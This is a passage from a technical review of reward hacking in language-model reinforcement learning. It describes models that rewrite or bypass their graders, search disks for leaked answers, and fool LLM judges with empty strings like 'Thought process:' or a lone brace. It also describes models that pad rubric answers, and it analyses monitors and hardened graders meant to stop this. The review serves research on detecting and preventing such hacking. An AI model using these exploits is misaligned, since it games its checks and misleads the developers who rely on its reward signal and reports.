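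The Qwen Team takes the lower pass rates as a sign that its precautions had made several known exploits less rewarding. The table can't establish this, because models may resort to these behaviours mostly on hard tasks. Suppose honest rollouts pass 90 percent of the time on easy tasks and 10 percent on hard ones, while rollouts that tamper with the grader occur only on hard tasks and pass 40 percent of the time. Tampering would then look worse than average. But GRPO compares rollouts on the same task, where those that tamper would pass four times as often as honest ones, so training would reinforce tampering.

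Some finished models search for leaked answers even when there are none. Gui (2026), in *Coding or Cheating?*, gave coding models 20 tasks from Linux, FFmpeg and LLVM, with no network access and no later project history. Nearly every model tried to recover the answer on some tasks. The models typically worked honestly until they got stuck, then searched the project's history, the version-control system's internal storage, and finally the rest of the disk. The attempts were concentrated on the hardest tasks.

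Gui believes the models learned this habit in training environments that leaked answers. The Maco-RL experiments make that plausible, but Gui tested only finished models, on tasks chosen to be hard enough to provoke hacking. If Gui is right, a model that starts a new training run with the habit could find a leak almost immediately.

### Graders the model can rewrite

Wu and Tang (2026), in *From Rebound to Remedy*, gave two small models write access to their own grader and watched hacking develop during training. The models, Phi-4-mini-instruct and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, wrote programs for medium and hard LeetCode problems. The reward was 0.5 for compiling and a further 3 for passing every test. The models could replace the function that ran the tests, although the prompt never suggested rewriting the tests.

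Many rollouts tried rewriting the tests from the first step, but most failed because the new tests still checked the answer and the models' own programs couldn't pass them. These rollouts earned no more reward than an ordinary wrong program. From about step 10 the models mostly went back to writing solutions, few of which were correct. At around step 25 they returned to rewriting the tests, this time with code that printed a message and checked nothing. This worked, and it soon dominated training. The sequence was the same for both models across five random seeds.

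The rewards explain why the second method spread so quickly. A program that compiles and has a 15 percent chance of being correct earns 0.95 on average, while a successful rewrite always earns 3.5. If the rewrite is the only success in a group of 16 rollouts, its advantage is 3.87.

The next table shows the models after 200 steps. Wu and Tang measured the models' hack rate with write access to the grader, and their correctness without it.

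| Model | Could rewrite the grader in training | Hack rate | LeetCode problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-mini | No | 2.5% | 15.2% |
| Phi-4-mini | Yes | 99.9% | 1.2% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | No | 1.9% | 6.8% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Yes | 78.9% | 1.9% |

Wu and Tang suspected that hacking returned because honest reward was scarce. To test this, they first replaced the medium and hard problems with easy and medium ones. Phi-4-mini then kept solving problems honestly and never returned to hacking, but Llama, which solved fewer of them, still went back to it. They also limited how many correct rollouts, out of the 256 in each step, could contribute to the update. As they lowered the limit from 50 to 10, hacking returned earlier in both models.

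In the second test, hacking began at a different time even though the grader, its flaw and the reward for exploiting it stayed the same. Measuring the grader alone could not have predicted that change.

Wu and Tang suggest that the period of honest work taught the models what a passing program looks like, which then helped them hack. A simpler possibility is that the models occasionally sampled a rewrite with no real checks, and training reinforced it because it always succeeded. Their experiments don't distinguish between these explanations. The date of onset also depends on how it is defined, since attempts to hack began at the first step but successful hacks began at about step 25.

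Qwen3-4B took much longer to learn to exploit a similar loophole, roughly 80 to 100 steps, even though its runs used the same learning rate and number of rollouts per step. It also trained on medium and hard LeetCode problems for 200 GRPO steps, and it could define its own version of the function that ran the tests. The prompt included the function's name but didn't mention that the model could replace it. Before training, the model hacked or tried to hack in only 0.09 percent of responses, equivalent to about one rollout every four or five steps.

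By the end of training, about 79 percent of the model's responses to the evaluation problems were hacks, and another 14 percent were correct but replaced the test function anyway. When the loophole was closed during training, the hack rate stayed near zero. In some runs, hacks later replaced the correct answers that had also rewritten the test function, so the model was unlearning how to solve the problems.

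Results varied more between random seeds when a monitor penalised hacking. Most of these runs either ended with almost no hacking or rose to a hacking rate of 40 to 60 percent. The average over seeds can therefore differ from every individual run. With a monitor that was right 90 percent of the time, the average was 15 percent, but only one run had learned to hack.

Removing every successful hack from the updates did not completely stop hacking either. Correct programs that also replaced the test function stayed in the training data, so the model kept learning to replace it, and hacking slowly rose to 0.9 percent. This resembles the leakage that Moya and colleagues describe, in which training on correct answers also strengthens an exploit.

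Being able to overwrite a grader doesn't guarantee that a model will learn to do so. In Countdown-Code, an experiment cited by Gupta and Joshi, the models had this ability, but only two of eight learned to hack through reinforcement learning alone.

### Hardening the grader and monitoring the model

The most direct way to stop a model from rewriting its grader is to run the grader where the model can't reach it. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) says the developers tested each submitted patch in a separate environment, so that the model's other changes to its workspace could not affect the grader. They also deleted later history and files that might expose the solution. A language model then inspected each submission that passed, and those it classified as successful hacks earned zero reward.

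*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) measures the effect of such precautions on 13 finished models. The tasks include processing data, investigating logs and speeding up programs. Each can be done honestly, but in the ordinary version the model can also access grading scripts and related files. In one case, o3 found a file of precomputed answers and copied them, using two tool calls instead of about eight. In another, DeepSeek-R1-Zero read the checking script, saw that it never loaded the required machine-learning model, and submitted an empty file along with invented results.

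Exploit rates on the standard tasks ranged from zero for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 to 13.9 percent for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. DeepSeek-V3, which shares R1-Zero's architecture and pretraining but had much less reinforcement learning, had a rate of 0.6 percent. This suggests that reinforcement learning encourages exploits, although the rest of the two models' later training also differed.

Thaman also made the tasks harder, with more data and tighter limits, while leaving the same exploits available.

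| Model | Standard tasks | Harder tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.0% | 1.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.0% | 1.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.6% | 3.9% |
| o3 | 11.8% | 19.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 13.9% | 22.3% |

All 13 models exploited the harder tasks more often. The increases for the two Claude models are not individually significant, but the overall pattern agrees with Wu and Tang's finding that hacking is more attractive when honest success is rare. Exploit rates also jumped at the fifth step of a chain of tasks, the first step where models could not check their own work.

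The hardened version restricted access to files, protected the grading code, checked output formats more strictly and verified intermediate steps. These changes reduced the average exploit rate from 6.5 to 0.8 percent, while the models' success rate barely changed, from 83.2 to 82.8 percent. The 6.5 percent figure is higher than the 4.6 percent average for standard tasks, so it presumably includes harder or longer ones. Because the models were not learning during the test, the result doesn't show whether hardening would prevent hacking in a long training run or only delay it until the policy found a subtler flaw.

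*The Verification Horizon* describes a training study of verification for agents, although Gupta and Joshi write that none exist yet. The Qwen Team trained Qwen-Turbo on software tasks with and without a monitor that reviewed every action in a rollout. The monitor reduced the reward for suspicious behaviour, such as searching for the original fix. After each interval of training, another model inspected recent rollouts for new shortcuts and added recurring ones to the monitor's list. The table gives average results on three versions of SWE-bench.

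| Result | Without monitor | With monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Passed the tests | 68.8% | 61.1% |
| Passed with a flagged shortcut | 28.6% | 0.6% |
| Passed without a flagged shortcut | 40.2% | 60.5% |

The unmonitored model scored higher on the tests even though it did much less of the work properly. Its share of clean passes fell sharply late in training, though its overall pass rate could stay high.

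The size of the improvement is uncertain because the same monitor was used to shape the training and measure the outcome. The monitored model may have learned shortcuts that the monitor did not detect. A flagged pass can also be a correct patch, since a model that looks up the official fix can submit correct code. *FrogNano* (2026) addresses a similar ambiguity by recording separately whether a model obtained hidden test content and whether it used that content in its submission.

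Developers keep finding such loopholes. In a statement about cybersecurity incidents, Anthropic wrote that reward hacking in reinforcement learning becomes harder to reduce as models advance, and that the company had renewed its efforts to fix or remove environments that encourage misaligned behaviour.

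## Language-model judges that accept superficial answers

A model can exploit a grader it can't tamper with if the grader accepts answers with no content. Language-model judges have given full reward to answers consisting only of a colon, a blank space or the words "Thought process:". Developers still use these judges because rule-based checkers reject many correct answers and some tasks, such as giving medical advice, have no single right answer.

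### How a judge reaches a verdict

In the simplest arrangement, the judge receives a question, a reference answer and the policy's response, and must reply only YES or NO. Li, Wu and Liu (2025), in *AdvJudge-Zero*, describe this decision as a comparison of two numbers. Before writing its first word, the judge gives every possible word a score. If z is that score, the verdict depends on the gap

F = z(No) − z(Yes)

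and the judge accepts the response if F is negative. Nothing in this calculation forces the judge to find a final answer in the response and compare it with the reference.

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, suspect that large judges solve the question themselves and compare the reference answer with their own solution instead of with the response. Their solution usually matches the reference, so they reply YES. When the researchers removed the question from the prompt, Qwen2.5-72B's false-positive rate on empty answers fell from 88 percent to zero on GSM8K, a set of grade-school arithmetic problems, and from 79 to 3 percent on the harder MATH set. On the two sets of general reasoning questions, it fell from 51 to 5 percent on one but only from 62 to 50 percent on the other, so judges solving the question themselves can't be the whole explanation.

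For open-ended questions, the judge often works from a rubric, which is a list of criteria with weights. It decides whether the response meets each criterion, and the reward is the weighted share that it credits:

reward = Σ wₖgₖ / Σ wₖ

Here wₖ is the weight of criterion k, and gₖ is 1 if the judge credits it and 0 otherwise.

A rubric reward can be wrong because the judge misapplies the rubric or because the rubric itself is flawed, and a better judge can fix only the first problem. Suppose a rubric for treating a sprained ankle gives 5 points for recommending rest, ice and compression, 3 for saying when to see a doctor and 2 for mentioning painkillers. A response that recommends only rest and ice, and says when to see a doctor, should score 3 out of 10. If the judge also credits the first criterion, it wrongly gives the response 8. Another response might meet all three criteria but also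 advise leaving the ice on for three hours. Even a perfect judge would give it 10, because the rubric has no penalty for dangerous advice.

### Empty answers that pass

Zhao and colleagues tested the judges with ten responses that contain no answer. Four were a blank space, a full stop, a comma and a colon. The others were phrases that might open a solution: "Thought process:", "Let's solve this problem step by step.", and the word "Solution" in English, Chinese, Japanese and Spanish. They submitted each one as the answer to every question in five datasets, three on mathematics and two on general reasoning. The table compares the false-positive rates with the judges' accuracy on VerifyBench, a benchmark of ordinary responses.

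| Judge | Average false-positive rate | Highest rate for one response on one dataset | Accuracy on ordinary responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B | 80.6% | 95.1% | 92.5% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 66.8% | 90.9% | 94.3% |
| GPT-4o | 14.6% | 53.6% | 94.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.6% | 31.0% | 89.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 12.4% | 57.7% | 95.0% |
| General-Verifier | 9.7% | 87.0% | 67.7% |
| o1 | 6.0% | 37.3% | 95.7% |
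| Multi-sub RM | 1.1% | 11.5% | 95.0% |
| Master-RM-7B | 0.1% | 2.9% | 94.5% |

A judge's accuracy on ordinary responses is almost no guide to how often it accepts empty answers. Qwen2.5-72B and Master-RM-7B are about equally accurate, but Qwen2.5-72B accepts two-thirds of the empty answers and Master-RM-7B almost none. The failures can also depend on the exact phrase and the dataset, so an audit that tried only a few phrases could easily miss the one that works. On problems from the AIME mathematics competition, General-Verifier accepted "Thought process:" 87 percent of the time and "Solution" 0.1 percent of the time. Claude Sonnet 4 accepted a blank space on 58 percent of MATH problems but on none of the questions in one of the general datasets.

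Larger judges did not reliably accept fewer empty answers. Among Qwen2.5 models, the 7- and 14-billion-parameter versions accepted fewer than the 32- and 72-billion-parameter versions. Asking a judge to reason first and taking a majority vote of five verdicts lowered Qwen2.5-72B's average acceptance rate for these answers from 67 to 51 percent, but raised Qwen2.5-7B's from 13 to 40 percent.

### A model that answered "Thought Process:"

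The researchers found the problem when one of their training runs failed. They were training Qwen2.5-7B on 30,000 questions, with Qwen2.5-72B as the judge. During training, the responses shrank to fewer than 30 tokens. On 5,000 other questions, the trained model answered 94 percent with just "Thought Process:" and nearly all the rest with similar openings. The judge accepted about 90 percent of these answers.

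As in the multiplication experiment, shared parameters help explain how one phrase could come to dominate the policy's responses. If a phrase passes on 90 percent of questions, the rewards from those questions keep making it more likely until the judge accepts 90 percent of all responses. The phrase was probably also easy to find, since honest solutions often begin this way and the policy only had to stop after the opening.

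To build a more robust judge, Zhao and colleagues started with 160,000 ordinary responses that Qwen2.5-72B had marked. They added 20,000 solutions by GPT-4o-mini, which they cut off after the first sentence and marked wrong. Training Qwen2.5-7B on both sets produced Master-RM-7B, which accepts almost none of the ten empty answers, even though its training data included none of them.

Most of the improvement seems to have come from the ordinary examples. Multi-sub RM, which was trained from Qwen2.5-7B on only the 160,000 ordinary responses, has an average false positive rate of 1.1 percent, compared with 12.6 percent for the original model. Adding the truncated solutions reduced the rate to 0.1 percent. Zhao and colleagues tested the new judge only on fixed responses and did not train a policy against it.

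Some newer judges still fail the same test. Li and colleagues tried the ten responses on several open models and measured how often a model accepted at least one of them. On MATH, this happened on 83 percent of questions for Qwen3-30B, 68 percent for Llama-3.3-70B and 61 percent for Gemma-3-4B. On GSM8K, it happened on more than 90 percent for all three. These figures are not comparable with the averages in the table, because a question counts even if the judge accepts only one of the ten responses. The newest of these models date from 2025, and neither paper tested the frontier models of 2026.

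### Ten training runs against the same judge

To see how often such a collapse happens, Li and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small policy, ten times on the same 500 MATH problems, with Qwen3-30B as the judge. Each run lasted 500 steps, with 16 responses per step. They then repeated the experiment on GSM8K and ran it again on both datasets with a hardened version of the judge.

The researchers fine-tuned the judge on 10,000 examples to make it harder to fool. Half were correct answers, and the rest included realistic wrong answers and short strings known to fool judges, both alone and inside plausible solutions. They called a run collapsed if the judge accepted at least 200 wrong responses out of 8,000.

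| Problems | Judge | Median wrong responses accepted | Mean | Collapsed runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | Original | 168 | 655 | 5 of 10 |
| MATH | Hardened | 40 | 42 | 0 of 10 |
| GSM8K | Original | 86 | 665 | 3 of 10 |
| GSM8K | Hardened | 17 | 27 | 0 of 10 |

With the original judge, 88 percent of the accepted wrong responses were empty. According to Gupta and Joshi, the collapses on MATH were locked in within about 170 steps. The policy received no hints about the flaw. The judge, the policy and the problems were the same in all ten runs, so chance determined which five collapsed.

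Runs counted as collapsed vary widely, because the threshold of 200 responses is only 2.5 percent of a run. Two of the three collapsed GSM8K runs had 236 and 275 accepted errors, and about four in five of their accepted responses were still correct. The third had 5,629 accepted errors, and only 7 percent of its accepted responses were correct. The means are much higher than the medians because a few runs had this many errors.

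Hardening the judge prevented all eight collapses, and the number of accepted empty responses fell from 11,594 to 74. But in two of the ten MATH runs with the hardened judge, responses still shrank to an average of fewer than 30 words, even though the judge accepted few wrong responses.

The hardened judge still had flaws. Li and colleagues searched for new strings and found 3,954. For about 10 percent of questions, at least one of these strings fooled the hardened Qwen3-30B. Across all the hardened judges they tested, the figure ranged from 8.75 to 31 percent. A policy would have to find the right string for each vulnerable question, which is much harder than learning to write nothing. But the runs lasted only 500 steps, so a longer run or a stronger policy might still find a string that works on many questions.

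A stronger policy, Qwen2.5-7B, did not collapse against the original judge in three runs on MATH. The judge accepted 96, 164 and 191 wrong responses, all below the threshold. The larger model solved more problems, so it had more reward from correct answers to learn from.

Changing the judge to General-Verifier, which writes out its reasoning before deciding, had the opposite effect. All five runs collapsed, and about half of all responses were incorrect but accepted. When a response broke off before reaching an answer, the judge supplied one in its own reasoning and then approved the response.

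Offline tests of this judge gave conflicting results. Li and colleagues found that it rejected the ten empty answers almost every time and was the most robust of the ten judges they compared. Zhao and colleagues found that it accepted a blank space on 67 percent of MATH problems. The results may differ because Li and colleagues' standard test limited judges to five tokens, which may be too few for one that reasons before its verdict. Even a reliable test of empty answers might not have revealed the weakness the policy exploited, which was that the judge accepted unfinished solutions.

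### A more accurate judge that failed in training

Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, tested whether improving a judge's accuracy also makes it a better source of reward. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics problems. A rule-based checker graded each answer first, and a judge then reviewed only the answers the checker had rejected, to recover correct ones written in an unusual format.

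Two of their judges are generative, meaning they write out their reasoning before giving a verdict. One is an existing 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model, and the other is the same model fine-tuned on about 20,000 examples of correct judgments. A third judge, xVerify-3B, is discriminative, meaning it gives a verdict directly. In the table, precision is the share of accepted answers that are correct, and recall is the share of correct answers that are accepted. Both are measured on answers that the rules had rejected.

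| Judge | Precision | Recall | Accepts meaningless symbols | In training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generative, original | 0.68 | 0.49 | 23.6% | No hacking seen |
| Generative, fine-tuned | 0.73 | 0.62 | 29.5% | Exploited from about step 450 |
| Discriminative (xVerify-3B) | 0.90 | 0.78 | 0.2% | No hacking seen |

To find when the exploit began, the researchers had GPT-4o rescore responses to 1,000 training questions at each checkpoint. At about step 450, the reward from the fine-tuned judge rose sharply above GPT-4o's score, which later fell steeply. The policy had learned to answer with a single character, such as an opening brace, or with long stretches of gibberish. The same judge failed at about step 400 on a second mathematics dataset and about step 200 on a set of general science questions. In the science run, even the best checkpoint scored 35.9 percent on a separate test, slightly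 below the model's 36.4 percent before training. The exploit may have begun earlier than these steps indicate, because GPT-4o sometimes accepts empty answers too.

Offline accuracy did not reliably predict which judges would be exploited. Of the two generative judges, the fine-tuned one had higher precision and recall, but it was the only one exploited. xVerify-3B scored higher than both and was not exploited. Its reward stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's score throughout, although this was a single run on one dataset.

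It is less clear why the policy did not learn to exploit the original generative judge, which accepted meaningless symbols nearly as often as the fine-tuned one. Huang and colleagues suggest that the policy was too weak to do so. This explanation is hard to accept because the same policy learned to fool the fine-tuned judge with a single character. The table's percentages are averages over many symbols and problems, but one symbol that nearly always works is enough to exploit a judge. Fine-tuning may have created such a symbol without changing the average much.

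Part of the difference could also be due to the prompts, if they were the same in training as in the offline tests. In those tests, the fine-tuned judge saw the question, while the original saw only the reference and the proposed answer. Zhao and colleagues found that removing the question makes judges much harder to fool.

Huang and colleagues recommend discriminative judges because these judges write no reasoning that a misleading answer could steer, and because their training focuses on telling right answers from wrong ones. The second reason has more support. Qwen2.5-72B accepted two-thirds of the empty answers even though it replied with only YES or NO, so skipping the reasoning is clearly not enough. Multi-sub RM and Master-RM-7B reply the same way, but they were trained specifically to judge answers and are far more robust.

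Judges with that training can also fail, as General-Verifier did. It had high offline accuracy in the experiments by Huang and colleagues, and on the second mathematics dataset it helped the policy reach an average score of 60.6, compared with 58.7 for rules alone. But every run by Li and colleagues with this judge collapsed. Their much smaller policy solved few problems and produced unfinished answers, which the judge handled badly.

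### Partial credit from a weak judge

Exploits of a rubric judge can be much harder to recognise than an empty answer, because the response may be long, relevant and partly right. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) studied such exploits on medical and science questions in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They trained Qwen2.5-7B with either a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, or a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, which had no influence on training, then rescored the responses with the same rubrics.

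Every 25 steps, the researchers looked at the criteria that the training judge had just begun to credit. They counted a credit as wrong only if all three panel members rejected it.

| | Medical, weak judge | Medical, strong judge | Science, weak judge | Science, strong judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the panel before training | 82.9% | 92.1% | 75.8% | 92.1% |
| Verdicts that wrongly gave credit before training | 10.3% | 4.8% | 19.8% | 5.5% |
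| New credits that were wrong | Rose from 39% to 65% | 15–21% | Rose from 63% to 75% | 19–28% |

Mahmoud and colleagues call the figures in the second row false-positive rates, but they are shares of all verdicts, since agreement, wrong credits and wrong rejections add up to about 100 percent in each column. The actual false-positive rate, which is the share of unmet criteria that a judge credits, must be higher.

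With the weak judge, 39 percent of new medical credits were already wrong at the first measurement. These mistakes did not begin with a sudden discovery, as empty answers do, and their kinds changed little during training. In 36 percent of the mistakes, the judge credited a criterion that the response had only partly met, such as by naming one of two required items. In 35 percent it credited something that the response had only implied or left incomplete, and in 29 percent it accepted a related but different point. The strong judge made the same kinds of mistake in similar proportions, but about a seventh as often.

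The rise from 39 to 65 percent does not by itself prove that the policy was exploiting the judge more. If 39 of 100 new credits are wrong at first and 26 of 40 are wrong later, the share rises to 65 percent while the number of wrong credits falls. This could happen because the policy is running out of real improvements to make.

Other measurements do show that training went wrong. The weak judge's reward kept rising after the panel's had levelled off. On HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with physician-written rubrics, the policy's score peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. With the strong judge, the score stayed near its peak. Policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters showed the same rise in wrong credits, so using a larger policy did not solve the problem.

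The evidence that the strong judge was still being exploited is less convincing. When medical and science experts marked a separate set of responses, GPT-OSS-120B agreed with them about as well as the panel members did. The panel rejected 15 to 28 percent of new credits, but some of those rejections may therefore have been mistakes. Unanimity offers limited protection against this, because judges tend to make the same errors. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which nine frontier judges together provided only about as much information as two independent votes.

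Mahmoud and colleagues also found a warning sign that needs no second judge. At each checkpoint, they gave the policy the rubric and asked it to write responses that met it. They then measured how probable those responses were to the same policy without the rubric:

Δ = average per token of [log π(y | x) − log π(y | x, C)]

Here π is the policy, x the question, C the rubric and y a response written with the rubric in view. Δ is normally negative and moves towards zero as the policy learns to write such responses without seeing the rubric. In all four runs, Δ peaked within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's score. With the weak judge, both peaked in mid-training, while the training reward kept rising almost to the end. Stopping at the peak of Δ would have avoided most of the damage, but this requires monitoring the run and doesn't show in advance when the problem will begin.

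### When the rubric asks for the wrong thing

Using the strong judge removed most of the errors in applying the rubric, but the trained policy still got worse in other ways. On the medical questions, the three models on the panel preferred the trained model's response on 86 percent of prompts when they used the rubric. Without the rubric, they preferred the untrained model's response on 78 percent.

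The rubric-free comparison rated each response from 1 to 7 on several qualities. Training with the strong judge raised completeness by 1.07 points but lowered factual correctness by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91. Responses grew to 2.8 times their original length and contained more false claims.

The rubrics rewarded this kind of writing. About 90 percent of their weight was on criteria that a response could meet by containing something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a type of formatting. Only 9 percent was on criteria that required the judge to check that claims were true or that something undesirable was absent. During training, the share of "containing" criteria met rose from 28 to 43 percent, while the share of the others met fell from 52 to 50 percent.

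Suppose a policy adds ten facts to a response, of which three match the rubric and two are false. The three matches raise the reward, but the false claims usually don't lower it. Rubric writers can easily list what a good answer should include, but they can't list every false or irrelevant statement a model might add.

Judge errors made this worse. The overall rating on medical questions fell by 2.26 points with the weak judge and 0.95 with the strong one. On science questions, it fell by 1.65 and 0.31 points, respectively. Using the strong judge therefore removed more than half of the decline, and the rubric probably accounts for much of the rest.

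The seriousness of the remaining decline depends on what the designers wanted. In the rubric-free comparison, the judges were explicitly asked about conciseness and told to pay special attention to false claims, so they were bound to penalise long responses with errors. A fall in the factual correctness of medical advice is hard to defend under any reasonable aim, though someone who cared mainly about completeness might still prefer the trained model.

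HealthBench could miss part of this problem because it also uses rubrics, and about three-quarters of their weight is on what a response contains. The policy trained with the strong judge improved on HealthBench's rubrics, but judges without a rubric again preferred the untrained model. Mahmoud and colleagues suggest adding criteria for specific faults or updating the rubric during training, but they tested neither. They also trained only once in each setting, so the size of the decline could change with another random seed.

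## How long the model takes to find a flaw

A flaw in a verifier has no effect on training until the policy samples a response that exploits it. The time to onset is therefore the wait for discovery plus the time the exploit then takes to become common enough to meet the chosen criterion. The wait can be calculated with simple probability, but the growth period is harder to calculate and can take much longer if the exploit is rare.

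### The wait for discovery

Suppose a policy uses an exploit in one of every 10,000 rollouts, and the verifier always accepts it. With 256 rollouts per step, discovery takes 10,000/256, or about 39 steps, on average. If h is the exploit's frequency, a is the chance that the verifier accepts it and N is the number of rollouts per step, then

expected wait ≈ 1/(N · h · a) steps

The table gives the expected number of steps for an exploit that the verifier always accepts.

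| Frequency of the exploit | 64 rollouts per step | 256 rollouts per step | 1,024 rollouts per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 16 | 4 | 1 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 156 | 39 | 10 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1,563 | 391 | 98 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 15,625 | 3,906 | 977 |

Individual runs vary widely around these averages. If each rollout has a one in 10,000 chance of finding the exploit and each step uses 256 rollouts, about one run in ten finds it within four steps, half find it by step 28, and one in ten still hasn't found it after 90 steps.

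The calculation assumes that the frequency stays constant until the model finds the exploit, but training on other answers can change it. If learning the task halved this exploit's frequency every 20 steps, just under half of all runs would never sample it.

A frequency of one in 10,000 is realistic for some exploits. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) studied 14 kinds of answer that can fool a language-model judge, including a lone brace, "Thought process:" and an unsupported claim that the answer is correct. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct gave such answers to mathematics problems 19 times in 174,760 responses, or about once in 9,200.

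### Why one reward is rarely enough

Lyu and colleagues trained this model for 300 steps against a judge that accepts a lone brace on 63 percent of problems. In 76,800 rollouts, the model gave only five answers of any of the 14 kinds. Some of these may well have earned reward, but hacking never became common.

To study how the exploits grew, the researchers first made them more common by fine-tuning the model on its own correct answers, with 0.3, 1.2 or 4 percent of the examples replaced by each kind of exploit. They then trained the model with GRPO against various judges, using 256 rollouts per step. They defined onset as the point where an exploit's share of test responses had risen by at least five percentage points and stayed there for two evaluations in a row.

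In the main runs, the exploits that reached onset had collected between 234 and 804 rewards by then. Their time to onset was roughly inversely proportional to the number of rewards per step they started with. No exploit that started with fewer than 1.92 rewards per step reached onset within 300 steps.

A simple model of growth explains this pattern. Suppose the verifier always accepts the exploit, and each reward raises its frequency by a small fraction δ. The exploit earns Nh rewards per step, so

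d(ln h)/dt = δNh

and the time it takes to grow from h₀ to h is

t = (1/h₀ − 1/h) / (δN)

If δ is 0.2 percent, within the range suggested by Lyu and colleagues' counts, an exploit needs about 350 rewards to double in frequency. With 256 rollouts per step, doubling takes about 24 steps from a starting frequency of 4 percent, but about 9,800 steps from one in 10,000. Discovering the rarer exploit would take only 39 steps on average. This rough calculation leaves out competition from correct answers and the effects of shared parameters, but it shows why a single reward rarely changes much.

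The value of δ depends on how the model is trained. Prime Intellect's *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026), a company research post, reports much faster growth with a learning rate of 0.0001; the runs by Lyu and colleagues used 0.000001. Llama 3.2-1B-Instruct wrote stories about an ancient forest and earned reward for including a particular word that the prompt never mentioned.

| Rewarded word | Frequency before training | Steps until half the stories contained it |
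|---|---|---|
| Forgotten | 7.81% | 11 |
| Midnight | 1.56% | 18 |
| Ocean | 0.47% | 44 |
| Copper | 0.31% | 45 |
| Tuesday | 0.16% | More than 100 |

With 128 stories per step, the model initially received only about 0.2 rewards per step for using "Tuesday", but by step 100 the word appeared in 47.7 percent of the stories. Prime Intellect concludes that any exploit the policy could produce is unsafe, however rare it is.

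This is consistent with the lower limit of 1.92 rewards per step. An exploit earning rewards at that rate would collect 576 in 300 steps, which is within the range that the successful exploits needed. The runs may have ended before rarer exploits could collect enough. The limit therefore depends on the run length and learning rate, and could be lower with a longer run or a higher learning rate.

The word experiment gives only a rough idea of how growth depends on starting frequency. "Forgotten" started out 25 times as common as "copper" but spread only about four times as fast, so the time a word took to spread was not inversely proportional to its starting frequency. The starting frequencies of the rarest words are also uncertain. All of the percentages match counts out of 640 stories, and if that was the sample size, "Tuesday" appeared in one story, "copper" in two and "ocean" in three.

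Larger batches shorten both parts of the time to onset, discovery and reinforcement, but not equally. Suppose a developer raises the number of rollouts per prompt from 16 to 64 and keeps the number of prompts the same. The policy then discovers a rare exploit about four times as fast. If the update averages over all rollouts, each one counts for a quarter as much, but the advantage of a lone success roughly doubles, from 3.9 to 7.9. Each lone success therefore pushes the policy towards the exploit about half as hard. Because these successes are about four times as frequent, the average push only about doubles.

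Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) found in *SimHack* that using more rollouts per prompt could make reward hacking begin earlier. They collected 325 runs in which small Qwen3 models solved LeetCode problems and could exploit the tests. They defined onset as the first step at which at least half the rollouts were hacks. A higher hacking rate before training did not always lead to earlier onset. Chance also had a large effect. When they split ten runs with identical settings into two groups of five, the groups' median onsets differed by 24 percent on average.

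### Eight settings with a known bias

The exploits in these experiments differed in frequency and in how naturally they fit into a good answer. Wang and colleagues studied the second difference with CHERRL, a training environment that adds a known bias to a language-model judge. They trained Qwen3-4B on VerInstruct, which tests whether a model follows instructions, and on the medical conversations in HealthBench.

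One judge scored each response against a rubric, which gave the clean score. A second judge looked for a particular habit and added a bonus if it found one:

reward = clean score + α · b

Here b is 1 if the response shows the habit and 0 otherwise, and α is the size of the bonus, which was 0.5 in the main runs. The researchers tested four biases:

- Lexical: particular words or phrases, such as "empower" or a closing "feel free".
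- Tone: blessings or other warm closing phrases.
- Self-praise: statements that the response is good or meets the user's needs.
- Format: a fixed structure with three parts.

Combining each bias with each dataset gave eight settings.

The researchers counted onset as the point when the average gap between the biased reward and the clean score reached a threshold and the habit appeared in a minimum share of the responses whose reward was near the maximum or higher. They smoothed both measurements over five steps and tried three thresholds for the gap (0.08, 0.10 and 0.12) and four for the share (15, 20, 25 and 30 percent). For each of the 12 combinations, they found the first step that met both thresholds. They took the most common of these 12 steps as the onset, and the earliest and latest as its range.

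| Dataset and bias | Onset | Range | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench, tone | 68 | 68–79 | 1.02 |
| HealthBench, lexical | 91 | 91–95 | 0.91 |
| VerInstruct, lexical | 116 | 115–161 | 1.09 |
| VerInstruct, format | 301 | 301–443 | 0.86 |
| HealthBench, self-praise | 460 | 460–466 | 0.57 |
| VerInstruct, self-praise | 478 | 478–492 | 0.53 |
| VerInstruct, tone | Never exploited | – | – |
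| HealthBench, format | Never exploited | – | – |

The latest onset took seven times as long as the earliest, even though the bonus was the same size. Wang and colleagues suspect that the policy never exploited two of the biases because the rewarded habits are rare on those datasets. Their explanation fits the calculation of the wait, but they report no starting frequencies to test it.

They interpret the onset as a measure of how easy a bias is to discover. But at the onset, the habit already appears in a substantial share of high-scoring responses, so a late onset could also mean that the policy discovered the habit early but its use grew slowly.

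### Habits that accompany good answers

The odds ratio in the table compares the odds of a habit appearing in successful responses, meaning those with a clean score above 0.5, with its odds of appearing in unsuccessful ones. If the habit appears in 10 percent of successful responses and 20 percent of unsuccessful ones, the odds are 10/90 and 20/80, and their ratio is 0.44. A ratio above 1 means the habit is more common in successful responses. Like conditional advantage, the odds ratio indicates whether learning the task will tend to strengthen the exploit.

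Wang and colleagues calculated the ratios from the first 60 steps of training and found that hacking generally began later when the ratio was lower. Self-praise had the lowest ratio on both datasets and the latest onset. Within each dataset, hacking of the three exploited biases began in order from the highest ratio to the lowest. The pattern was less consistent across datasets, since the lexical bias on VerInstruct had the highest ratio but only the third-earliest onset.

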